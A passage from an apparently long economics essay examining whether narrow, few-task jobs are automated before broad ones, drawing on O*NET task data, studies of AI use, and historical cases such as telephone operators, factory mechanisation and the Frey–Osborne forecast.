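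Three hand-picked occupations are weak evidence, so Demirer and colleagues estimated the relationship across all 872. They used a strict definition of exposure, which covers tasks that a language model could speed up by itself (14 per cent of all tasks), and a broad one, which adds tasks that the model could speed up only with extra software (44 per cent in total). The table gives the coefficient on the index, which should be negative if scatter reduces the use of AI. It includes the O\*NET results from the paper's October revision.

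| Version and definition of exposure | All occupations | Within major occupation groups | Within minor occupation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, strict | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| February, broad | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| October, broad | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

Only the three coefficients in the middle row are statistically significant. The first means that when the index is 0.1 higher, the share of tasks people do with Claude is 2.3 percentage points lower. None of the October coefficients is significant, and their sizes can't be compared with February's because they are in standard deviations.

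A mismatch in the controls probably explains much of the February result. The index tends to fall when more tasks are exposed, because more of them can then join a chain. In February, Demirer and colleagues measured scatter using the broad definition of exposure but controlled only for the share of tasks exposed under the strict one. Some of the apparent effect of scatter could therefore have come from the amount of exposure. In October, they controlled for the broad share, and the result was no longer significant.

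They also added a second test, on 525 groups of business processes such as procurement and order management. Practitioners had recorded the steps in the order they do them. The coefficients were −0.35, −0.26 and −0.34, all significant. However, the researchers had to copy each step's exposure and usage labels from the O\*NET task closest in meaning, and only 4 per cent of the steps then counted as done with AI. The evidence for the effect of scatter now comes from routine company processes with rather rough labels, and no longer from occupations.

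The order that GPT-5-mini supplied may explain why the effect does not show up in O\*NET. When Demirer and colleagues varied the prompt, two prompts typically gave the same order for about four in five pairs of tasks. Many tasks also have no fixed place in a sequence. A truck driver, for example, changes a tyre whenever one bursts. A language model might also put tasks next to each other because they are similar. Similar tasks tend to suit AI equally well, so clusters could appear in the data even if nobody hands whole chains of tasks to AI.

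The usage labels are incomplete too. Demirer and colleagues counted 2,347 tasks as done with AI and treated all the others as manual, including any that people do only with ChatGPT or a company's own system. The tasks treated as manual also include 1,017 for which people had used Claude, but Anthropic could not classify the conversations or withheld the results for privacy. Wrongly labelled tasks can break up real chains, so people may use AI for adjacent tasks more often than the data show. But if Claude is unusually popular for certain kinds of work, the gaps could also create false clusters.

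The findings on neighbouring tasks changed little between the two versions. Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that people were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or after. With controls for the occupation group or the type of activity, the difference was still 4 to 6 points. This link may not be causal. Long chains are also still rare, since the average run of AI tasks was only 1.45 tasks long.

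### Why a job's breadth can change

Firms decide which tasks to combine in a job, and technology affects that decision. In the long-run part of their model, Demirer and colleagues calculate what a firm pays for each job as

cost = total skill of the job's tasks × (total time for the tasks + hand-off time)

A firm pays for all of a worker's skills all the time, even when the worker uses only one. For example, a professor still earns a professor's wage while wiping the board. A cheaper worker could do it, but the lecture would have to wait while someone found that worker and explained what to do.

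In one of their examples, three tasks need skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing the work to someone else takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. Three specialists cost 18.5, and one worker who does everything costs 30. The cheapest arrangement costs 18, with one worker doing the first two tasks and another doing the third.

AI can make the jobs in this arrangement narrower or broader. If it lowers the skill needed for the first task from 3 to 1, the cheapest option is to use three specialists, at a cost of 10.5 compared with 11 for the old arrangement, and jobs get narrower. If AI instead cuts the third task to a tenth of its former skill and time, the firm's cheapest option is to give all three tasks to one person, at a cost of 13.4 compared with 14.0, and the job gets broader. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict in general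 whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models when automating a task splits a job and when it broadens it. In his model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so combining tasks means paying an expert's wage for simple work, while splitting them forces the next worker to reconstruct what the last one did. Automating a task splits the job if the machine has standardised interfaces that make its output easy to pass on. It can broaden the job if running the machine requires knowledge the worker already has. AI can also move the boundaries between jobs without automating anything, by making it easier to take over someone else's work.

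Gans also finds that a strong bundle may protect only the most expert workers. The senior job survives, but the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. A forecaster who looks only at the senior job would miss this loss.

So the breadth of a job depends partly on the technology that firms have now, and it may change before AI can do the whole job. Pay is hard to predict for the same reason. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans points out that estimates of AI's effect on wages usually assume that the mix of tasks stays the same, although a skill that had no influence on pay before AI can become the most important one afterwards. There is little evidence so far on how quickly jobs are changing in this way. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (November 2026) says there is limited direct evidence on how AI reshapes the mix of tasks in real projects.

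### A small inseparable job and a large separable one

Suppose an airport employs ten air traffic controllers and ten office clerks. The controllers' job has three tasks that have to be done together. The clerks' job has twenty tasks that take equal amounts of time and are easy to separate. AI becomes able to do two of the controllers' tasks and twelve of the clerks'. The airport still needs all ten controllers, but if the amount of office work stays the same, four clerks can do the eight remaining tasks. The broad job loses six of its ten posts before the narrow job loses any, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

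Suppose AI also learns to do the controllers' third task, and the law allows the airport to use it. The airport can then replace all ten controllers at once, while the four clerks stay. The rule therefore correctly predicts which occupation disappears first, even though it wrongly predicts which one shrinks first.

Garicano's view partly agrees with the rule. According to Markus' Academy, he expects AI to take over jobs made up of clean, easily checked tasks first, because they require less autonomy from AI than jobs with many connected parts. His view differs from the rule on jobs with several tasks, where the rule is based on the number of tasks and his view on how easily the tasks can be separated. O\*NET lists the tasks but not how hard they are to separate, so forecasters can measure breadth much more easily than separability.

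## How broad jobs are according to occupational task data

Estimates of job breadth from O\*NET depend on who writes its task lists and what its surveys ask. The National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010) traces the lists to a 1990s field test, in which researchers picked 7 to 30 critical tasks for each of 80 occupations from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an older government reference work. Analysts now write and revise the tasks mainly from information they find online, according to O\*NET. Workers can also suggest missing tasks, and *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme uses these suggestions to decide whether to add new ones. O\*NET's *Task Statements* now has 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation.

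The survey for registered nurses in the US Department of Labor's *Appendix F Establishment Work Activities Questionnaire* (2025) lists 29 tasks, the same number as O\*NET OnLine lists for heavy-truck drivers. Nurses first say whether each task is relevant to their job. If it is, they choose how often they do it, from "once per year or less" to "hourly or more often", and rate its importance on a five-point scale. At the end they can add up to five tasks of their own. The survey has no question about how long a task takes.

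O\*NET calls a task "core" if at least 67 per cent of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. All other tasks are "supplemental". O\*NET's *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations, but the samples are small, usually 20 to 40 workers per occupation according to Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*.

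### From survey answers to shares of work

In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) use the frequency answers to estimate how workers divide their labour among tasks. They first convert each answer into a number of times a year.

| Survey answer | Times a year |
|---|---|
| Not relevant | 0 |
| Once per year or less | 1 |
| More than once per year | 4 |
| More than once per month | 24 |
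| More than once per week | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times per day | 780 |
| Hourly or more often | 2,080 |

The highest value is one for every hour of a full-time working year. Bouquet and Sheffi then average over all workers in the occupation, including those who never do the task. Suppose 60 per cent of workers find a task relevant, and half of these do it daily and the other half more than once a week. The average is 0.6 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 109 times a year. The task's share of the job is

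share = times a year for this task ÷ times a year for all the occupation's tasks

This equals a share of working time only if all tasks take equally long each time a worker does them. Bouquet and Sheffi assume they do, because O\*NET has no data on how long tasks take.

To measure how unequal the shares are, they use the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. For a job with K tasks, they calculate

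normalised Gini = sum of the differences in share between all pairs of tasks ÷ (K − 1)

The result is 0 if all tasks have equal shares and 1 if a single task takes up the whole job.

Two invented jobs have five tasks each. The office assistant does all five daily. The packer packs orders every hour, fetches stock several times a day, checks delivery notes daily, cleans the bench twice a week, and counts the boxes twice a month.

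| Task | Assistant, times a year | Assistant, share | Packer, times a year | Packer, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 260 | 20% | 2,080 | 64% |
| Second | 260 | 20% | 780 | 24% |
| Third | 260 | 20% | 260 | 8% |
| Fourth | 260 | 20% | 104 | 3% |
| Fifth | 260 | 20% | 24 | 1% |

The two jobs are equally broad by task count, but the assistant's normalised Gini is 0 and the packer's is 0.74. The packer's figure is the sum of the differences within the ten pairs of tasks, 2.95, divided by 4.

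### How concentrated real occupations are

Bouquet and Sheffi calculated these measures for 290 occupations, which account for about 65 per cent of US labour. The median occupation has 19 tasks and the mean is 29. On average, the three largest tasks make up 31 per cent of the work and the five largest make up 46 per cent. If a worker split the year equally among 19 tasks, any three would take 16 per cent, so most occupations have a core of larger tasks.

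Occupations in the data are much broader than the one-task job in arguments for the rule. The largest task takes up 12 per cent of the work on average, so a machine that did only that task would leave 88 per cent of the job. The mean normalised Gini is 0.355, about the same as for a five-task job with shares of 37, 24, 19, 12 and 8 per cent. This puts the typical occupation about halfway between the assistant's job and the packer's.

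The mean task count is above the 75th percentile of 27, so a few very long lists must be pulling it up. Many of these lists are probably long because Bouquet and Sheffi merged O\*NET's occupations into the broader categories of the US census. The 661 occupations they started with had only about 18 usable tasks each. In an appendix covering 329 categories, the longest list has 589 tasks, far more than any one person could plausibly do.

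Larger occupations have longer task lists. When Bouquet and Sheffi weight occupations by their full-time-equivalent workforce, the mean rises from 29 tasks to 36. The share of the three largest tasks falls only slightly, to 29 per cent. The normalised Gini rises to 0.378, which means workers in larger occupations divide their work among their tasks more unequally. Merging may again explain some of this, if the largest census categories combine the most O\*NET occupations.

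Bouquet and Sheffi do not name the narrowest or broadest occupations, but they have released the data needed to rank them. They print every task's share of the work for only one occupation, farm labour contractors, who recruit and supervise farm workers and have seven tasks. Supervising takes up 24 per cent of the work, employing foremen 18 per cent and paying wages 17 per cent. These three tasks together take up 60 per cent, nearly twice the average for an occupation's top three tasks, which makes the job narrower than average. By normalised Gini, however, it is broader than average, at only 0.27. The two measures disagree because three of seven tasks would take up 43 per cent of the work even if all seven had equal shares.

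The estimates for a single occupation are also imprecise. The standard error for paying wages is 7.3 percentage points, so that task could easily be the contractors' largest or one of their smaller ones. Many occupations would be nearly tied in a ranking by breadth, and a new survey could reverse their order.

### Narrow work and pay

In census data on 838,747 workers, Bouquet and Sheffi find that pay is higher where work is more concentrated, the opposite of what one would expect if narrow jobs were mostly low-skilled. Among workers of similar age, education, gender and industry, hourly pay is 8.5 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in the normalised Gini. The difference is about 6 per cent when they also allow for how much of the work is routine. The number of tasks has no detectable link with pay.

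The link between concentration and pay weakens as work becomes more routine. In occupations two standard deviations less routine than average, each additional standard deviation of concentration is associated with 10 per cent higher pay. This falls to 4 per cent in occupations one standard deviation more routine than average, and is indistinguishable from zero in those two standard deviations more routine. The reason may be that workers who concentrate on a difficult task become experts in it, as air traffic controllers do, while those who concentrate on a simple task become easy to replace.

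The result, however, depends heavily on how one weights the tasks. With O\*NET's importance ratings instead of frequency, pay is 4 per cent *lower* for each standard deviation increase in concentration. Bouquet and Sheffi reply that importance ratings do not measure how workers divide their labour, which is surely right. But they also treat the positive link with pay as evidence that their own task shares are sound, even though they accept that theory could predict a link in either direction.

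Weighting tasks by how often they are done could produce part of the link between narrowness and pay. Suppose a manager spends a month each year writing a strategy. That task gets almost no weight because it happens once a year, so the job looks more concentrated in other tasks than it is. If well-paid jobs contain more of these rare but long tasks, they will look narrower than they are. I am therefore wary of concluding that narrowness raises pay.

 

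Even so, none of these results supports treating "narrow" as another word for "low-skilled".

### What the task lists leave out

Duration matters most for jobs in which one task takes up most of the day. A truck driver who mainly drives might answer that driving happens "daily" and checking load documents "several times per day". Checking documents would then get three times as large a share of the job as driving. If the driver instead chose "hourly or more often" for driving, it would still count for only eight times as much as a daily task. With eighteen other daily tasks on the list, driving would be assigned a 31 per cent share of the job. If each of those tasks took five minutes, driving would actually take up six and a half hours of an eight-hour shift, or 81 per cent. The shares may therefore fail to identify the jobs that the rule is about.

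Bouquet and Sheffi tested their assumption by recalculating the shares as if non-routine tasks took longer than routine ones. The original shares explain 86 per cent of the variation in the new shares if non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56 per cent if they take five times as long. They think durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, but a ten-hour drive takes 120 times as long as a five-minute look at the load documents. The test also lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same factor, so it doesn't account for jobs that mix long and short non-routine tasks.

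Splitting tasks more finely changes a job's concentration as well as its task count. If the invented packer's list replaced "packs orders" with four hourly tasks (choosing a box, wrapping the goods, sealing the box and labelling it), the packer would have eight tasks. The largest share would fall from 64 to 22 per cent and the normalised Gini from 0.74 to 0.47, although the job would be the same.

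An occupation's task list can be much broader than any one worker's job. The nurses' questionnaire includes handing instruments to surgeons, delivering infants, doing research and managing a unit's budget, and presumably few nurses do all four. In the extreme case, half the workers in an occupation do only one task and the other half do only another. Averaging their answers gives two tasks with equal shares and a normalised Gini of 0, even though every worker has a one-task job. *Partial Job Automation* (Mouton, 2025) reports survey evidence that workers in the same job differ in their tasks, and that the mix changes with the technology they use.

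O\*NET's sampling may hide some of these differences. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), an official filing on the survey's methods, explains that asking a hospital about its bricklayers burdened the hospital and made the interviewers less credible. The survey therefore looks for workers in the industries and sizes of workplace where their occupation is most common. A hospital bricklayer may well have a broader job than one on a building site, but is unlikely to be in the sample.

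The survey records how often workers do each task but not situational variety, meaning how much the circumstances change from one time to the next. The closest substitute in Bouquet and Sheffi's data is a language model's classification of each task as routine or non-routine. The model's instructions gave truck driving as an example of non-routine manual work, and picking and sorting as an example of routine manual work. This classification separates two narrow jobs that concentration alone would group together, but it is only a yes-or-no judgement about each task.

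### Testing the rule directly

Neither Bouquet and Sheffi nor Freeman and colleagues test whether task count or concentration predicts automation or AI use. Demirer and colleagues' study of Claude comes closer, but their index measures how scattered the exposed tasks are rather than task count or concentration.

Freeman and colleagues tested something related to narrowness in 371 occupations from 2005 to 2015. They compared workers' answers to the O\*NET surveys at the start of that period with later changes in each occupation's share of employment. Workers' ratings of their jobs' existing level of automation explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in those changes, and the time they said they spent making repetitive motions explained even less. No single attribute in the surveys explained more than 4 per cent.

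This is some evidence against the rule, though repetitive motion is a poor measure of narrowness. A secretary may type all day while doing a dozen different tasks, and a controller may do one task with little repeated movement. The period also ended before firms had language models, and employment depends on many other things, such as wages and which industries are growing.

A direct test of displacement would need a regression of roughly this form, with one observation per occupation:

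change in employment = a + b × exposure + c × concentration + d × (exposure × concentration) + controls

The rule implies that d is negative, so the same exposure leads to more job losses where work is more concentrated. If task count replaces concentration, d should be positive. The coefficient c alone is not enough to test the rule, because narrow occupations might shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as imports. The controls would have to include routine work, physical work, situational variety and growth in demand, since each could make narrow jobs look more or less vulnerable than they are.

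A similar regression could explain the use of AI, and the share of working time that people hand over to AI would be a better outcome than whether they use it for at least one task. With the latter, broad jobs would appear to adopt AI first merely because their task lists are longer. If people used AI for each task with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that they used it for at least one task would be 52 per cent in an occupation with 7 tasks and 95 per cent in an occupation with 29. Measuring the share of working time requires estimates like those in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*.

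Researchers would also have to measure breadth before firms adopt AI, because jobs can change a lot while keeping their names. Between 2005 and 2015, the share of workers who reported a lot of repetitive motion rose from 47.9 to 48.7 per cent. Freeman and colleagues calculate that shifts in employment between occupations would have lowered the share by 0.6 percentage points on their own, but changes within occupations raised it by 1.3. If AI also narrows some occupations and broadens others, a survey taken afterwards would not show whether a job's breadth affected how soon it was automated or was a result of AI.

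Even a well-designed test might not detect a modest effect. With 290 occupations, a simple correlation must be at least about 0.12 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and errors in measuring breadth would push any real correlation closer to zero.

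## What earlier waves of automation show

Older technologies offer a different kind of evidence, because historians already know which jobs machines ended and which they left alone.

### The elevator operator and the jobs that survived

Elevator operators are the clearest case for the rule. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen 2016) traces the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Many had disappeared by then, but Bessen attributes only the loss of elevator operators mainly to automation. Other occupations disappeared because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a new technology made them obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* gives totals of 32 lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence.

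Elevator operators did little besides driving the car and working the doors, so they fit the rule, but they are only one example. If 50 of the 271 occupations were narrow and narrowness made no difference, there would still be an 18 per cent chance that the one occupation that machines eliminated was narrow. The other 49 narrow occupations would count against the rule, but people seldom think of them because jobs that survive are less memorable.

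Bessen reports that machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers rose. Cloth became so cheap that sales grew more than fiftyfold, enough to offset the fall in labour per yard. Barcode scanners cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19 per cent, yet the number of cashiers grew after shops widely adopted the scanners in the 1980s. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 per cent a year from 2000. Bessen was writing in 2016, so that growth may since have ended.

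A machine can do most of a task and leave the rest to a person, as scanners did at checkouts. A job with only one task therefore doesn't have to disappear all at once. It can be partly automated for a long time, just as a broad job can, and during that time employment depends on demand.

### Why telephone operators lasted so long

The US telephone industry employed nearly 190,000 operators in 1930, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Large exchanges divided this work finely. An "A" operator answered the caller, timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. A "B" operator had an even narrower job, completing the connection at the other end up to 1,000 times an hour.

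Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most US telephones, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and did not replace its last local operators until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why the change took so long.

Part of the reason is that the switches AT&T tested in the early 1900s neither saved much money nor improved the service. But Feigenbaum and Gross think it mattered more that AT&T had built its whole business around operators. To do without them, it had to change its telephones, directories, billing and buildings, teach customers to dial, and persuade regulators to accept new prices. It also had to add letters to the dial, which had only digits, because callers in large cities asked for exchanges by name.

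Feigenbaum and Gross model this with a firm that has n activities. Each activity has its own task, and all of them share one more, which at AT&T was connecting calls. Machines lower costs by an amount that depends on α. Using the same method, manual or mechanical, for an activity's own task and the shared task also lowers costs, by an amount that depends on β.

| What the firm automates | Cost per unit of output | Cost if n = 10, α = 0.2 and β = 0.15 |
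|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 − β) × n² | 85 |
| Only the shared task | (1 − α/2) × n² | 90 |
| Everything | (1 − α − β) × n² | 65 |

With these invented numbers, automating only the shared task makes the firm worse off, because the machine no longer fits the work around it. Automating everything would save a lot but would require eleven investments instead of one.

Automation was delayed because the operator's main task, connecting calls, was linked to the work of other departments. A list of the operator's own tasks would not show these links. Garicano's idea of separability suggests another explanation, that operators' other duties, such as timing calls and writing tickets, were hard to separate from connecting calls. Feigenbaum and Gross reject this because AT&T easily reassigned those duties to other workers when the machines arrived.

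Those links explain the first thirty years better than the next sixty. After 1919, the size of the local market mattered most. A network with Q subscribers has Q × (Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for a city with 45,000 subscribers. Manual switching therefore became increasingly expensive as a city grew, and machines paid off in the largest cities first. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly switched to dialling, compared with 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of smaller ones.

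Operators in large cities also had the narrowest jobs, since those in small exchanges did a bit of everything. So AT&T automated narrow jobs before broad ones, as the rule predicts, but market size alone would have produced the same order. Some of AT&T's small competitors instead installed Strowger's switches early in rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock.

Once a city automated its telephone exchanges, operators were displaced quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross studied smaller cities, most of which converted all at once, and found that the number of operators fell by nearly half. Telephone companies hired more clerks and mechanics, but their total employment still fell by about 30 per cent. The remaining operators were older on average and handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. So even in this very narrow occupation, people still handled the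 harder calls after machines took over the simplest ones.

Like AT&T, state-owned telephone services automated slowly, taking from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. Elevator operators also kept their jobs long after the automatic elevator was invented. According to Fox News, it dates from 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one. For both telephone and elevator operators, the narrowness of the job is a better guide to how completely machines could eventually replace people than to how soon they did.

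### Which factory operations used machines

In 1894 Congress asked the US Commissioner of Labor to study how machinery was affecting work. Government agents compared how more than 600 products were made by hand and in modern factories. They recorded every operation, who did it, how long it took and whether steam or water powered it. The report, *Hand and Machine Labor*, came out in 1899 but was too complicated for the statisticians of the time to summarise. Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised it in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019).

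These records are useful because they include narrow jobs that machines did not take over. Making a batch of men's laced shoes took 72 different operations by hand and 173 in the factory. Across all the products, the median number of operations per worker was two in hand production and one in the factories. Power drove only 48 per cent of these factory operations, so narrowness alone was not enough to bring in machines. In the shoe factory, people still sorted leather by eye and cut out some of the parts with knives and scissors.

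The agents also noted how each factory operation corresponded to the old hand operations. The table shows how often factories used steam or water power for each kind of correspondence. The middle column, from the 2019 paper, counts single operations. The last column, from *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022), counts a whole group of related operations as powered if any one of them was.

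| What the factory did with the hand operation | Single operations using power | Groups using power at any step |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it the same | 47% | 48% |
| Split it into several | 62% | 78% |
| Merged several into one | 81% | 74% |
| Reorganised several into several others | 66% | 88% |
| Added an operation that hand production lacked | 37% | not included |

The middle column is the better test, because in the last column a hand operation that the factory split into five has five chances to count as powered. The middle column gives the rule some support, since factories used power more often for operations they had split up than for those they had left alone, as Smith and Babbage would have expected. But they used it most often where they had merged operations. For example, a heavy-duty sewing machine could attach a shoe's outsole and lock its shank in place in one step, while a shoemaker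 did this in two steps with two kinds of awl.

The direction of cause is unclear in either case. Managers may have bought machines because the work was already finely divided, or they may have divided the work to suit the machines. Merging may often be a direct result of the machine, which would make the 81 per cent unsurprising. The sample is also not random, because the agents looked for the most modern factories they could find.

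The kind of action also mattered. For the 2022 paper, an expert in the history of technology sorted the verbs in the agents' descriptions by whether any machine could do such work by the end of the nineteenth century. The expert judged that machines could cut, sew, smooth and stitch, which are repetitive actions, but had little or no ability to oversee, finish or mark, which took judgement and varied from case to case. The published totals imply that factories used power in about 61 per cent of the operations in the first group and 28 per cent of those in the second. The expert already knew which work machines had taken over, so this is not a fair test of forecasting. But it suggests that machines were more likely to take over a narrow job if the worker did it the same way each time.

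### Who lost the work

Many of the workers displaced in the nineteenth century had broad jobs. A village blacksmith made rakes, ploughs, tools and pans from start to finish and also ran a small business. Factories undersold the smith by dividing the work among many people and using powered machinery for some of it, although no single machine could do the whole job. Blacksmiths turned to repairs or closed their shops, and by the end of the century the manufacturing census no longer counted blacksmithing as a separate industry.

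The blacksmith's wide range of tasks gave him no protection, because the threat came from a competitor that had organised the work differently. A forecast based only on when a machine could do all of a blacksmith's tasks would have missed that threat. Powered machinery may not have been the main cause of such changes. In another analysis of the 1899 records, Atack, Margo and Rhode attribute only 7 to 15 per cent of the loss of skill in factory work to powered machines, and a larger share to the division of labour.

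Overall, factory production took about a seventh of the labour time of hand production, yet manufacturing employment grew enormously. Many of the new jobs were narrow, and the machines created some of them, such as tending steam engines or inspecting goods that had passed through many hands.

Computers sometimes moved work from narrow jobs to broader ones. Before desktop publishing, a graphic designer drew a page, sent it to a typesetter and marked up corrections on what came back. Software let designers do the whole job on screen, so the number of designers grew while the number of typesetters fell. Bessen finds a similar pattern in US data from 1980 to 2013. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's own use of computers was associated with about 1.7 per cent faster employment growth a year, but occupations grew more slowly the more that other workers in their industry used computers.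 The net effect was only about 0.45 per cent a year. People in narrow jobs may therefore lose work to colleagues with better tools long before a machine can do the work alone.

### When technology reaches only some of a job's tasks

Case studies cannot show how much any of this matters across the whole economy. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, tried to measure it with US census data from 1850 to 2020. They adapt a model from research on AI use inside firms, in which new technology makes machines cheaper for particular tasks and workers shift their time to the others. Leaving out changes that affect the whole economy, the model implies

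change in employment = −a × average exposure + b × spread of exposure + effect of productivity in the industry

Exposure here means how closely an occupation's tasks match new inventions of any kind, not just AI. Higher average exposure lowers employment if machines replace workers in a task more readily than cheaper output raises demand for the occupation. A wider spread, meaning more variance in exposure across the occupation's tasks, raises employment through much the same focus mechanism as in Gans and Goldfarb's model. The last term reflects the extra demand for labour when an entire industry becomes more productive.

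The model does not include the number of tasks in a job, but it has implications for narrow jobs. If an invention gives one task an exposure of 1 and leaves the others at 0, then in a job with n equally important tasks, average exposure is 1/n and the variance is (n − 1)/n².

| Tasks in the job | Average exposure | Spread of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
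| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When a machine does only one thing, a job made up of that one task has the highest average exposure and no spread to offset it, so the model is consistent with the rule. Schmidt and colleagues find that an 1883 sewing machine patent was closest to the work of sewing machine operators, while tailors had lower average exposure, concentrated in a few of their tasks. But if an invention gives every task an exposure of 1, the average is 1 and the spread is 0 however many tasks the job has, so breadth gives no protection.

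To measure exposure, the researchers had a language model with web search list tasks for each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about fourteen per occupation on average. They then compared the wording of each task with summaries of patents. A task counts as exposed to a patent if the two texts are more alike than 95 per cent of the task-patent pairs for that period, and the task's exposure is the share of new patents that pass this test.

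Over a decade, employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less in occupations whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher. Among occupations with the same average exposure, it grew 6 to 7 points more in those whose spread of exposure was one standard deviation higher. Offsetting one standard deviation of extra average exposure would therefore take nearly two of extra spread. Over twenty years, the estimates are 21 to 24 points less growth for the higher average exposure and 8 to 13 points more for the higher spread. From 1910, when the census began to record industries, employment also grew faster across all occupations in industries where patenting had accelerated.

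Firms may direct inventions at occupations where workers are becoming scarce, which would distort these estimates. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also predicted each occupation's exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, and got similar results. But employment growth varied between occupations by about 75 percentage points a decade, and even if the effects are causal, exposure, its spread and the basic controls account for less than 5 per cent of that variation.

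The estimates are also close to zero between 1880 and 1920, when the factories in the 1899 report were replacing craftsmen. Schmidt and colleagues suggest several reasons, including immigration, better transport and machines that helped workers instead of replacing them. Another is that the census often gave factory jobs different codes from the craft jobs they replaced, which makes it hard to follow work as it moves from a broad occupation to several narrow ones.

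These results support a modified rule, that a job is safer if technology applies to only part of it. They do not test whether broad jobs are safer in general. Every task on a list has equal weight, so a trucker's driving would count no more than the paperwork. A language model that writes every list in the same style may also hide real differences in breadth.

The link between inventions and employment also depended on the kind of task. Exposure of manual tasks to new inventions was associated with falling employment throughout the period. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment until the 1960s and falling employment afterwards, while exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no consistent effect. Assuming that AI will mainly replace cognitive tasks that need little experience, Schmidt and colleagues expect it to shift demand towards occupations with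 lower pay and less education, the reverse of the twentieth-century pattern.

### What automated jobs have in common

Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, tested how well 251 job features from O\*NET predict how automated a job is. They used 1,505 expert reports on the automation of 832 types of US job between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two existing measures of vulnerability to automation explain about 15 per cent of the variation in the reports. The 25 best O\*NET features explain about 55 per cent.

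The strongest predictor is whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. *Automation*, Hanson's blog post about the results, names only this one of the 25 predictors. It doesn't mention repetition or variety, though either could be among the other 24. Equipment-paced work is often repetitive, but narrow work isn't always equipment-paced. A data-entry clerk, for example, can have a very narrow job and still choose how fast to type. The predictor is also partly circular, since people on a production line keep pace with the equipment because the line is already automated. It may be better at identifying jobs that machines have already changed than jobs they will change next.

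The features that predicted automation stayed the same for twenty years, and most fit traditional machinery. Reported levels of automation did not rise significantly, although jobs acquired more of the features associated with automation. Hanson acknowledges that the experts' standards may have changed, in which case a job rated "highly automated" in 2019 could have been more automated than one with the same rating in 1999.

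Changes in reported automation predicted neither pay nor employment, whereas Schmidt and colleagues found losses. The results may differ because the two studies measure different things. Patents may reflect a technology that lets another occupation or a competitor take the work, as happened to typesetters and blacksmiths, while the expert reports cover only automation within the job. An effect that shows up over more than a century could also fail to appear in twenty years of rough ratings.

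## Which occupations are rated as exposed, and where AI is used

Earlier machines mostly handled goods and figures, and AI can do things they could not. Researchers therefore also rate occupations by what AI could do in them, often before anyone has used it there. Most of these ratings start from a list of tasks but seldom measure how broad a job is, so they test only indirectly whether narrower jobs are automated sooner.

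### A forecast from 2013

Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the best-known early forecast in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning experts, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. An algorithm then learned how these labels related to nine O\*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and estimated a probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent employed 47 per cent of US workers.

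None of the nine ratings measures how many tasks a job combines. The forecast gave air traffic controllers, whose job is narrow but needs constant judgement, a roughly one in ten probability of automation, and gave general office clerks, whose job is broad but mostly routine, more than nine in ten. The forecast for these two occupations fits the older theory about routine tasks and contradicts the rule about narrow jobs.

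Frey and Osborne suggested that the occupations they rated as high risk could be automated in perhaps a decade or two. Thirteen years later, some of those occupations are still large. They gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent probability of automation and heavy-truck drivers 79 per cent, yet official projections show both occupations growing until 2034. This does not refute the forecast, because it was about what computers could do, not about employment. But the ranking has held up badly for desk work. It put lawyers and writers below 5 per cent because the method treated originality and social skills as obstacles to automation, but language models now draft contracts and articles.

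Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people in the same occupation do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but in an international survey of workers' tasks, only about a quarter of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used the survey to estimate a risk for each worker's job instead of giving everyone in an occupation the same one, and the share of US jobs at high risk fell to about 9 per cent.

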